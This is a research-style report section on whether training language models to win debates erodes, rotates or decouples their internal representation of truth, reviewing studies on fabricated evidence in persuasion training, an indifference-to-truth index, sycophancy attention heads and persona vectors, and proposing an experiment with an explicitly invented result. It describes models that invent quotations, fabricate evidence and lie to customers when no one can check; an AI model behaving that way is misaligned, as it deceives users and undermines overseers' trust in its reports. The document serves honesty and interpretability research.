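A debater that can tell whether its side is correct can choose its arguments accordingly. A hypothetical example compares two approaches by their win rates against a fixed opponent.

| Approach | Defending the correct answer | Defending the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping claims | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Narrow, careful claims | 0.75 | 0.35 |

A debater that knows the truth makes sweeping claims for Canberra and careful ones for Sydney, and wins (0.85 + 0.35)/2 = 60% of the time. A debater that doesn't know has to use one approach throughout. Its better option is to be careful, which wins 55%. Knowledge is worth five percentage points here. If R(s, side) is the win rate of approach s, the general expression is

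V = ½[maxₛ R(s, correct) + maxₛ R(s, wrong)] − maxₛ ½[R(s, correct) + R(s, wrong)]

V can't be negative, because a debater that knows the truth can always ignore it. V is zero whenever the same approach is best for arguing both true and false positions, as with a judge who cannot tell good arguments from bad. If sweeping claims win 60% of the time and careful ones 40%, whatever the facts, training favours sweeping claims everywhere and knowing the truth doesn't help the debater win.

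Knowing the truth can also lower a debater's win rate if that knowledge shows in its speeches. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives this as a reason for assigning each debater one specific statement, since its debaters had been trained to be truthful and might otherwise have drifted towards a shared position. The advantage that Carro and colleagues found for models defending their prior stance could be partly due to this effect, although the judge's bias explains it equally well. In the example, suppose the debater concedes in 10% of its wrong-side speeches and loses all of them. Averaged over both sides, this lowers its win rate by ½ × 0.10 × 0.35, or 1.75 percentage points. Training could recover that loss by erasing the knowledge, but the debater would then lose the five points that the knowledge adds. If training instead stops the knowledge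 from affecting the speech's conclusion, the debater recovers the loss and keeps the five points.

If the judge can tell, then, the reward favours partial decoupling over erosion. The truth would stop influencing which answer the model argues for but would still influence how boldly it argues. Pushing a trained debater's activations along the truth direction should then change how cautiously it argues but not what it concludes. If the judge can't tell, erasing the knowledge earns the same reward as stopping it from influencing the conclusion, so this reasoning gives no grounds to expect one over the other.

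Real judges fall between these extremes, and the evidence suggests that knowing the truth has helped debaters less than hoped. One reason to keep track of the truth is to foresee an opponent's rebuttals, but Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttals affected the verdicts. Their judge was 77% accurate after debates and 75% accurate after reading speeches from two sides that had not seen each other's arguments. Verdicts were equally accurate after single-round debates, which left no room for rebuttal.

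*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a narrower condition for useful debate, requiring that the critic be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and that the judge check the critic's position instead of accepting it as evidence. If either requirement isn't met, the critic gains little by being right.

Kenton and colleagues came close to creating a judge that can't tell which side is right by switching off its written reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic learned to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the generator had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the generator reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought its focus back to the mathematics. In terms of the example, the reply made bluffing riskier, so knowing which side was right became more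 useful.

In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train critics. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do so accurately, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly. So a debater may learn little even from a reward for conveying the truth if the judge's verdicts are noisy or hard to change.

Training can also damage things that the reward doesn't measure. No part of the debate reward depends, for example, on how the model answers when someone simply asks for the capital of Australia. The instruction-following examples in Arnesen and colleagues' first stage give plain question answering some protection, as does the limit on drift.

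### Fabrications that a trained model stops recognising

The closest thing to evidence for erosion is in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). They trained two small Qwen3 models to prosecute cases from the 1674 to 1913 trial records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prompt lists the evidence, the model argues its case over three turns, and another model playing a juror estimates the probability of conviction. The reward is the rise in that probability. Unlike a debater assigned sides at random, the model always argues for conviction, and no defence counsel replies.

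When the juror started at a 0.1 probability of conviction, the smaller model raised that probability by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after 100 training steps. Invented evidence also increased, from about one claim per game to more than six.

Wei and colleagues then collected fabrications from before, during and after training, and asked each version of the model whether each claim was a true fact about the case. They asked once with only the case file and once in the middle of the prosecution, with an instruction to answer truthfully for the court record. Later versions accepted more of the same fabrications as true, and all versions accepted more of them in the middle of the prosecution. The fabrications became easier to spot as training went on, so the later models were not simply producing subtler ones.

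Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrications are hallucinations and not deliberate deception. If so, training to persuade had weakened the model's grasp of what the evidence contained, which is the behavior we would expect if its truth representation had eroded. But every claim in the test was false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "True" would make the same additional errors even if it could still separate fabrications from real evidence as well as before. Only including real evidence in the same test could rule this out. Although the paper describes the test as probing, the researchers questioned the models and did not read their activations. The facts were also in the prompt, so the result provides little evidence about knowledge stored in the weights, such as the capital of Australia.

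A second experiment in the same paper fits decoupling better. The researchers kept the persuasion reward and also trained the models to recognise fabrications, using real, paraphrased and subtly altered evidence as well as invented claims. The models became almost perfect at this but still used nearly as many misaligned strategies (fabrication, misrepresentation and coercive language) per game. When the researchers instead penalised those strategies, the models used far fewer of them but barely improved at recognising fabrications.

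The models' final accuracy shows that a model can learn to win by dubious means and to identify fabricated evidence at the same time, so rewarding persuasion does not necessarily erode a model's truth representation. Being able to recognise a falsehood did not make these models much less likely to use one. Their final accuracy doesn't prove that the information was there all along, because the extra training may have taught them something they had lost.

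### An index of indifference to truth

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this gap directly. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without regard for truth, and the paper applies the idea to language models trained on human feedback. In the main test, a shopping assistant has private information about three products, and a customer asks for a particular feature. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model claimed that the cheapest product had that feature.

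| The assistant's information | Before training for user satisfaction | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The information is missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused or merely stopped reporting what it knew, Liang and colleagues compared its claims with a measure of belief. They put the question to the model in multiple-choice form and took the probability it gave to the first token of the answer. With p as this belief and y as the explicit claim (1 for "true" and 0 for "false"), the index is

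BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|, where r(p, y) = [(μ₁ − μ₀)/σₚ] √(q(1 − q))

μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs for statements the model claims are true and false, respectively, σₚ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements claimed to be true. The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs and near 1 when they are unrelated. Because it uses the absolute value of r, the index is also near 0 for a model that always claims the opposite of what it believes, but the sign of r distinguishes this model from one whose claims follow its beliefs.

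After training, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues interpret this as a loss of commitment to reporting the truth, more than confusion about it, which this report calls decoupling. The size of the effect deserves some caution because an appendix analysis of two GPT-4o models lists an index of 0.952 beside a correlation of −0.48, for which the formula gives 0.52. The training also rewarded good news for the customer, so the model may have learned a bias towards "yes" that training with randomly assigned sides would not teach.

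If the index were applied inside a debate, it would be high for any debater that follows instructions. Suppose a model assigns a belief of 0.95 to each true statement and 0.05 to each false one.

| Statement | Belief | Asked plainly | Assigned Canberra and Toronto | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
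| Ottawa is the capital of Canada | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toronto is the capital of Canada | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Index** | | **0** | **1** | **0** |

In the fourth column, the average belief is 0.5 both for the statements the model defends and for those it rejects, so the correlation is zero. The correlation would also be zero before any debate training, so the index is informative only for answers given outside debate.

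The index measures belief by the probability of an answer, which is itself an output. If advocacy training changed the model's multiple-choice answers and free-form claims together, they would still agree and the index would stay low, even if a probe could read the original answer from the activations. Testing a trained debater for decoupling would therefore require measuring its multiple-choice answers, its free-form claims and its activations.

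### Heads that carry someone else's answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of models that give up a correct answer when a user states a wrong one. The researchers used science questions that the model answered correctly when asked plainly but incorrectly after the user named another option. They then patched the output of single attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) from the plain run into the run with the user's opinion. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer.

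Two groups of attention heads mattered in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the earlier layers, a few "opinion heads" bring in the user's choice. After layer 16, "answer retrieval heads" fetch the answer the model will give. The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice rather than the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues copied the opinion heads' output into an unrelated question, the probability of the first question's wrong answer rose only about a fifth as much as when they copied the retrieval heads' output.

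The model could still give the correct answer when the opinion was blocked. Patching four opinion heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Switching off a single head restored up to 44% of the correct answers and lost at most 6% of those on plain questions.

The same study compared this model with its base version. The ten strongest retrieval heads had an average effect of 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the tuned one. The average for the ten strongest opinion heads more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the tuned model. Tuning apparently left the mechanism for answering unchanged but strengthened the influence of a stated opinion on it.

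The retrieval heads survived tuning, but this does not show that the truth did, because these heads carry whichever answer the model is about to give. When the user stated a wrong opinion, probes could read the wrong answer from them, just as they could read the right answer without that opinion. A variant in which the user only asks "Are you sure?" gives better evidence that the truth can persist under pressure. A different set of heads then suppresses the original answer, and several of them strongly encode the correct answer while doing so. However, the model had already stated the correct answer in that variant, so the heads could have picked it up from the conversation.

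An assigned side resembles a stated opinion, since both name an answer in the prompt that the model then supports. Advocacy training might therefore work mainly by strengthening the attention heads that carry such an answer from the prompt into the output. This could leave the truth direction and its influence on plain answers unchanged. That outcome differs from erosion, rotation and lasting decoupling, though during a debate it could easily be mistaken for decoupling. Asking the model a plain question would distinguish the two, because the heads would have no assignment to carry.

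### How much support each outcome has

Most of the evidence from activations counts against erosion of the truth representation. Jayabahu's reward-trained models lied to every rival, yet a probe fitted on both roles recovered the secret bit perfectly. Mallen and colleagues found in 2024 that probes fitted on truthful answers usually recover the correct answer from the middle layers. Neither study involved debate, and the bit appeared in Jayabahu's prompt, but in both studies the models' false answers depended on the context, as a debater's do. Jayabahu also mentions reports of probes losing accuracy during reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a frozen probe might fail on a trained debater for reasons that have little to do with advocacy.

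| Outcome | Strongest evidence | Main weakness | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Fine-tuning turned truth directions by 14 to 70 degrees in Sturgeon and colleagues' models, and refitted probes still worked | None of the training rewarded winning | Fairly strong for some rotation, unknown for its size |
| Decoupling outside debate | Claims followed beliefs less closely after training in Liang and colleagues' study | The reward favoured one kind of claim, and belief was itself an output | Moderate |
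| Erosion | Wei and colleagues' later models accepted more fabrications as true | The test included only false claims and read no activations | Weak |

The rating for erosion depends most on the judge. An experimenter could train two debaters on the same questions with randomly assigned sides, one with a judge who can check the evidence and the other with a judge who responds only to style. The experimenter could then refit a truth probe to each debater, using speeches for both sides. If the truth representation survives because knowing the truth helps a debater win, the truth should be harder to read in the second debater. If the probes did equally well, the representation would have survived without help from the reward.

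## What probe readings would show about a change of persona

If a truth probe behaves differently after a model has trained to win debates, that alone doesn't show that the model's persona has changed, or that it has become dishonest. A truth probe separates true statements from false ones, but honesty depends on what a speaker does with the facts. To show a change of persona, researchers would also need an account of what a persona is, a way to measure one, and evidence about behaviour that the probe doesn't cover.

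### Characters that a model can play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot's behaviour is best understood as role-play. A model trained to predict text can continue the words of many kinds of speaker, and the prompt influences which kind. On this account, a model that argues for Sydney is playing an advocate, just as it otherwise plays a helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that this view can be read as denying that there is any individual there. There would be only a model, which is very unlike a person, and a series of short-lived characters. The question of whether the model itself is honest might then have no answer.

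Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict how training on response y to prompt x will change the Assistant, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training should make the Assistant more like that character. For example, if developers train a model to say that it doesn't know its system prompt, instead of declining to reveal it, the Assistant should become more willing to lie about other things.

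This account is fairly reassuring about models that argue assigned sides. Marks and colleagues compare a child who wins praise for bullying with one who wins praise for playing a bully in a school play, and who therefore learns to act. Similarly, training on insecure code produces much less broad misalignment when the prompt asks for insecure code. When a prompt openly assigns Sydney, a speech for Sydney is weak evidence that the speaker is dishonest. However, the prompt doesn't ask for invented quotations, which Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to use because they worked.

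Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. For a dishonest character D and an honest one H,

P(D | speech) / P(H | speech) = [P(D) / P(H)] × [P(speech | D) / P(speech | H)]

Suppose the odds of D against H start at 1 to 19. If both characters would write an accurate, one-sided speech for Sydney when asked, rewarding that speech leaves the odds unchanged. If D would invent a quotation in 20% of speeches and H in 1%, rewarding one invention raises the odds to 20 to 19. These figures are illustrative, and Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning strictly as this kind of updating is probably too strong.

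Some evidence also counts against relying on the framing. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code and on the same code presented as educational. The insecure version pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers at the first training step. After training, though, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time with the insecure framing and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time with the educational one. These rates are low, but the educational framing did not protect the model in this case.

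A persona may also fail to explain everything the model does. Marks and colleagues describe a possible "router", a simple mechanism that selects which character to play. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged could learn to switch characters until one keeps them engaged, even though no character has that aim. Similarly, rewarding a debater for winning could favour whichever character persuades the judge. The system as a whole would then select for persuasion regardless of truth, even if each character seemed sincere.

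### How to compute a persona direction

Researchers measure personas with much the same arithmetic they use for truth. Anthropic describes *persona vectors* as patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains how to find one for a trait such as sycophancy.

1. Write one instruction that elicits the trait and another that suppresses it.
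2. Have the model answer the same questions under each instruction.
3. Use another model to score the answers, and keep the coherent ones that express the intended character.
4. Average the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for the two instructions.
5. Subtract one average from the other, which gives v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

The dot product of v with the average activation of a new answer gives that answer's position along v. Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations while it writes should make the trait stronger or weaker.

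Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona directions at many points in the training of OLMo-3-7B and found usable ones within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The earliest were roughly 73 degrees from the direction at the end of pre-training (a cosine of about 0.3), yet early directions could still steer the fully post-trained model. A frozen persona direction can therefore keep working after the model's own direction has rotated substantially. This result covers only a few traits and ordinary post-training, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a wider map of traits survives fine-tuning. An experiment on debaters should therefore use both frozen and refitted persona directions.

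Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the model's usual character instead of a single trait. They had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, with five prompts and 240 questions for each role. They averaged the activations for each role, discarding answers in which the model had not taken it on. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the model behaving normally minus the average across all the fully adopted roles:

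a = h̄(default) − (1/n) Σ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the average for role i. This axis closely matches the main direction along which the roles differ. Consultants and reviewers are near the Assistant end, and bards and ghosts are near the opposite end.

The lawyer persona is also near the Assistant end of the axis. Models prompted to be lawyers typically gave legal advice while still describing themselves as AI systems. A debater could therefore argue for Sydney while hardly moving along the axis. A large movement wouldn't identify the new character either, because Lu and colleagues found angels and demons at a similar distance from the Assistant, although demons gave more harmful answers.

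The position also depends on the user's latest message, which explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the next response. The persona vector itself differs between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that the cosine with the English persona vector was 0.918 for high-resource languages and 0.713 for low-resource ones. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore need to use the same messages in the same language.

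### Character or style

A direction that separates advocates from assistants could reflect only an advocate's confident manner. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Personascope* that a persona's manner doesn't reliably predict its conduct. They prompted GPT-4o to become "Spiral", a persona with a distinctive mystical voice. It scored 0.81 out of 1 for adopting the identity, but it refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 out of 100 on a test of alignment. They also used four methods to give GPT-4.1 a Voldemort persona. All four versions gave his name as their own, but when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version based on examples in the prompt refused and the other three gave advice. These tests concern harmful conduct more than honesty, so they don't show how a debater would behave.

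Nadaf tested whether directions for character and style coincide inside a model. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same responses after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activation gave a small set of directions, called a subspace, for each of four subjects. He combined these into a shared persona core and built a style core from contrasts such as formal and casual writing. About 82% of the persona core lay outside the style core.

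The persona directions also affected what the model learned. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the figure was 0%, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that the directions capture more than style, but it comes from one model. Removing them also prevented the model from learning the bad advice itself. Like deception probes trained on one statement under two instructions, the persona directions could also capture anything else that the instructions change.

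Beckmann and Butlin instead frame the dispute as one between shallow roles and deeper personas. They define a persona as a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that recurs across contexts, and a persona vector as a "gateway" that opens up many related behaviours at once. They cite models that converged on similar directions after fine-tuning on unrelated kinds of bad advice. A model that defends Sydney on request would be playing a role, whereas one that started misleading people in unrelated tasks might have taken on a new persona. They acknowledge that the evidence for distinct personas, rather than a smooth range of characters, is still partial.

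Beckmann and Butlin take the reversals reported by Lampinen and colleagues as evidence that truth directions are relative to the current persona. If so, a truth probe shows what the current persona accepts, and no probe reading can establish what the model accepts apart from any persona. The evidence doesn't require such a strong conclusion, because a probe refitted on the conversations where the reversals occurred might still have recovered the facts.

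Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on how a persona persists. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as a conscious being and edited the stored activations from the model's earlier turns, pushing them towards the Assistant persona without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit, and always called itself a language model with it. A debater's earlier speeches could likewise keep it in character after the debate ends, so a test for a lasting change needs a fresh conversation.

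On balance, persona directions appear to reflect more than style, but no existing direction would identify a dishonest debater. Researchers could find a better one by having the model play two advocates who write in the same persuasive style, one who uses only real evidence and one who invents evidence when it helps. Each would defend true and false answers equally often, so the two would not differ on average in the truth of their answers or the side they were assigned. The difference between their average activations would be a fabrication direction. It could still reflect the instructions rather than the fabrication, so researchers would have to test it on speeches in which the model invented evidence without being told to.

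### Four explanations of a trained debater

Imagine that a model has completed thousands of debates with randomly assigned sides. At least four explanations could fit its speeches for Sydney.

- It plays an advocate when asked. Outside debate, it is as honest as before.
- It has become a dishonest advocate. It still knows that the capital is Canberra, and it will mislead people in other situations when that helps it.
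- It has become indifferent to truth. It says whatever works, and the facts have little influence on what that is.
- Its picture of the facts has changed. It no longer represents Canberra as the capital, or it represents the question as uncertain.

The table shows the most likely pattern under each explanation. "Truth probe" here means a probe refitted on speeches for both sides, and the last row covers tasks with no assigned side.

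| Measurement | Advocate on request | Dishonest advocate | Indifferent to truth | Changed picture of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe during debate | Separates true from false | Separates true from false | Probably separates them, perhaps less well | Fails or favours falsehoods |
| Truth probe on plain questions | Unchanged | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Fails or favours falsehoods |
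| Default answers | Correct | Correct when nothing is at stake | Change with wording or audience | Wrong or unstable |
| Retraction under challenge | Gives up false claims, keeps true ones | Keeps false claims that are useful | Gives up true and false claims about equally | Defends falsehoods it accepts |
| Persona directions | Move in debate, then return | Stay nearer fabrication outside debate | May move away from the Assistant, or not at all | Need not move |
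| Claims when there is something to gain | Accurate | False when nobody can check | Convenient, whether true or false | Follow the mistaken picture |

A liar and an indifferent speaker can be hard to tell apart, because both may tell a customer that a camera is waterproof when it isn't. The difference should appear when the customer can test the camera before paying. A liar then has a reason to admit the truth about a camera that would fail the test, and to keep saying that a waterproof one is waterproof. An indifferent speaker may also become more careful, but to the same degree about both cameras.

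If the model's picture of the facts has changed, it is more likely to have lost confidence in both answers than to have come to believe that the answer is Sydney. Under random assignment, it defends each answer equally often, so its training gives it no consistent false answer to learn unless the judge systematically rewards one of them. More than one explanation can also be true at once. A model might lose track of a few debated facts and also become generally dishonest.

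### What a working or failing probe leaves open

A truth probe that still works after training doesn't show that the persona is honest, because a liar also knows the truth. Jayabahu's reward-trained models lied to every rival while a probe recovered the secret bit perfectly. Suppose the probe has a 95% chance of working whether the model is an honest advocate or a dishonest one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so by Bayes' rule a working probe doesn't change the odds between the two. It is evidence only against the explanation that the model's picture of the facts has changed.

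A probe's failure does not by itself show that the persona has changed. The probe can also fail because of aliasing, if its training examples never separated truth from the assigned side. Rotation can make it fail even with good training examples. If the truth direction turned by 90 degrees, a frozen probe could fall to chance while the model answered every question exactly as before.

If a probe fails even after refitting, that would be evidence that the model has lost information about the facts or represents it non-linearly. It would not be evidence of a new persona, since an honest persona can also be mistaken. Changes in persona and in factual representation can cause each other, as emergent misalignment suggests, but measuring one does not measure the other.

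### Designing the experiment

To distinguish between the four explanations, researchers could start with one model and about 900 factual questions. They would first establish the model's default answer to each question, then use a third of the questions for debate training, keep a third out of training for comparison, and use the rest to fit the probes. Each group should include some questions that the model consistently gets wrong by default, so that researchers can tell whether the probes track the truth or the model's default answer.

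One copy of the model would train by arguing randomly assigned sides. Another would train on the same questions, with the same judge and number of updates, but would defend only true answers. Both copies would learn to persuade, so a difference between them would be better evidence of the effect of arguing for falsehoods. The control is imperfect because true answers are easier to defend, so the two copies would also receive different rewards. Comparing both copies with the original model would show what persuasion training does by itself. At least three training runs for each copy would show how much the results vary by chance.

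The researchers should start measuring early and repeat the measurements at every checkpoint. Nadaf found that his first-step measurement predicted changes in misalignment about as well at step 20 as at step 375, and Jayabahu's probe readings collapsed within a few checkpoints.

1. Have each model write speeches for both sides of questions from the debated and undebated sets.
2. Score both candidate answers after each speech with a frozen truth probe and a refitted one. Both probes would learn from speeches for true and false sides, on the questions reserved for fitting.
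3. Ask the same questions plainly in a new conversation, and score the same answers there too.
4. Challenge the model on true claims as well as false ones, so that stubbornness doesn't pass for belief.
5. Record its position on the Assistant Axis and the fabrication direction, using only tokens that the model wrote.
6. Give it a sales task with no assigned side, adapted from Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant. Customers could check the product in half of the conversations.

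Comparing probe readings on debated and undebated questions helps to distinguish a change of persona from a loss of specific facts. If the model lost only the facts it had argued about, the readings would change only on the debated questions. A change of persona should also affect the undebated questions and the sales task.

The wording of the challenges can greatly affect the model's response. In one test, Berczi and colleagues asked a model fine-tuned as Voldemort to step out of character. They got the response they were looking for 80% of the time with a leading question and never with an open one. The challenge should therefore ask what the model now thinks without suggesting that it was lying or acting.

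These measurements can show that two things changed together, but only a causal test can show whether the model uses the information that a probe reads. Researchers would shift activations both ways along the refitted truth direction on plain questions, record how often the model's verdict changed, and compare that rate with the rate for random shifts of the same size. If shifts along the truth direction lost their effect after training, that would suggest decoupling, provided that the direction had affected verdicts in the original model and no other direction had taken its place.

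A similar test applies to persona. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which limits how far activations can move along a direction. To cap movement towards fabrication, the rule is

h ← h − v · max(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the fabrication direction scaled to length 1 and τ is the highest position allowed. If h · v is 5 and τ is 2, the rule subtracts 3 units along v. It leaves activations below the limit alone. Lu and colleagues used a cap in the other direction, to keep models near the Assistant, and cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on standard tests of ability. They had to cap several layers at once.

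If capping the fabrication direction reduced false sales claims and capping random directions did not, the direction would do more than reflect a persuasive style. A failure to reduce them would be less informative, because a prompt might have overridden the cap. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality prompts consistently overrode steering, so the cap should be tested where no prompt asks for advocacy. Researchers could also remove the direction throughout training, as Nadaf did, but they would have to check that the model still learned to debate.

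### An invented result

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the experiment gives the following averages at the final checkpoint, with similar results for debated and undebated questions. The Assistant Axis is scaled so that the original model's usual position is 1 and the average role is 0. On the fabrication direction, 0 is the average advocate who uses real evidence and 1 is the average advocate who invents evidence. Both positions come from the sales task.

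| Measurement | Original model | Trained on true sides | Trained on assigned sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen truth probe, wrong-side speeches (AUROC) | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Refitted truth probe, wrong-side speeches (AUROC) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Refitted truth probe, plain questions (AUROC) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Correct default answers retained | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| False claims retracted under challenge | 94% | 90% | 68% |
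| True claims retracted under challenge | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| False sales claims, customer cannot check | 4% | 6% | 52% |
| False sales claims, customer can check | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| Position on the Assistant Axis | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Position on the fabrication direction | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

A rotation of the model's truth direction explains the probe readings better than a change in what the model represents as true. After training on assigned sides, the frozen probe's AUROC falls to 0.41, which on its own could suggest that the model no longer represents the facts correctly. But the refitted probe still scores 0.93 on the same speeches, and the model has kept nearly all of its correct default answers. Some of the frozen probe's decline comes from persuasion training in general, since the probe also got worse in the model trained only on true sides.

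Indifference to truth also fits poorly. The model gives up 68% of false claims under challenge but only 6% of true ones. When customers can check, it falsely claims a feature in 7% of conversations about products that lack it. If it still claims the feature in 97% of conversations about products that have it, then the truth strongly influences what it says, at least when a lie would be caught.

That leaves the two kinds of advocate. The sales task assigns no side and doesn't ask for false claims, yet the model makes them in 52% of conversations when customers cannot check. With 500 of these conversations, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap from the control's 6%. Variation between training runs could be larger, but if all three runs agree, playing an advocate on request doesn't explain the false claims.

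The persona readings fit the same conclusion, but only the fabrication reading helps support it. Both trained models moved about the same distance along the Assistant Axis, probably because both were trained in persuasion. Only the model trained on assigned sides moved far along the fabrication direction. Suppose that capping this direction cuts that model's false claims to customers who can't check them from 52% to 14%, while capping random directions leaves the rate at about 51%. Suppose also that shifting activations along the truth direction still changes most of its plain verdicts, as it did in the original model. The best interpretation would then be that the model has become a dishonest advocate but still represents the facts internally.

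Different results would change that verdict. If the control had also made false claims in about half of these conversations, the cause would more likely be training to persuade than training to defend falsehoods. If the model had claimed the feature equally often whether or not the product had it, even when customers could check, indifference to the truth would be the better explanation. If the false claims had appeared only in sales tasks, the model might have learned to treat selling as another kind of debate, which would be a narrower change than a new persona. Repeating the test with a different task, such as a progress report that the model could falsify to hide its own mistake, would help show whether the change is that narrow.
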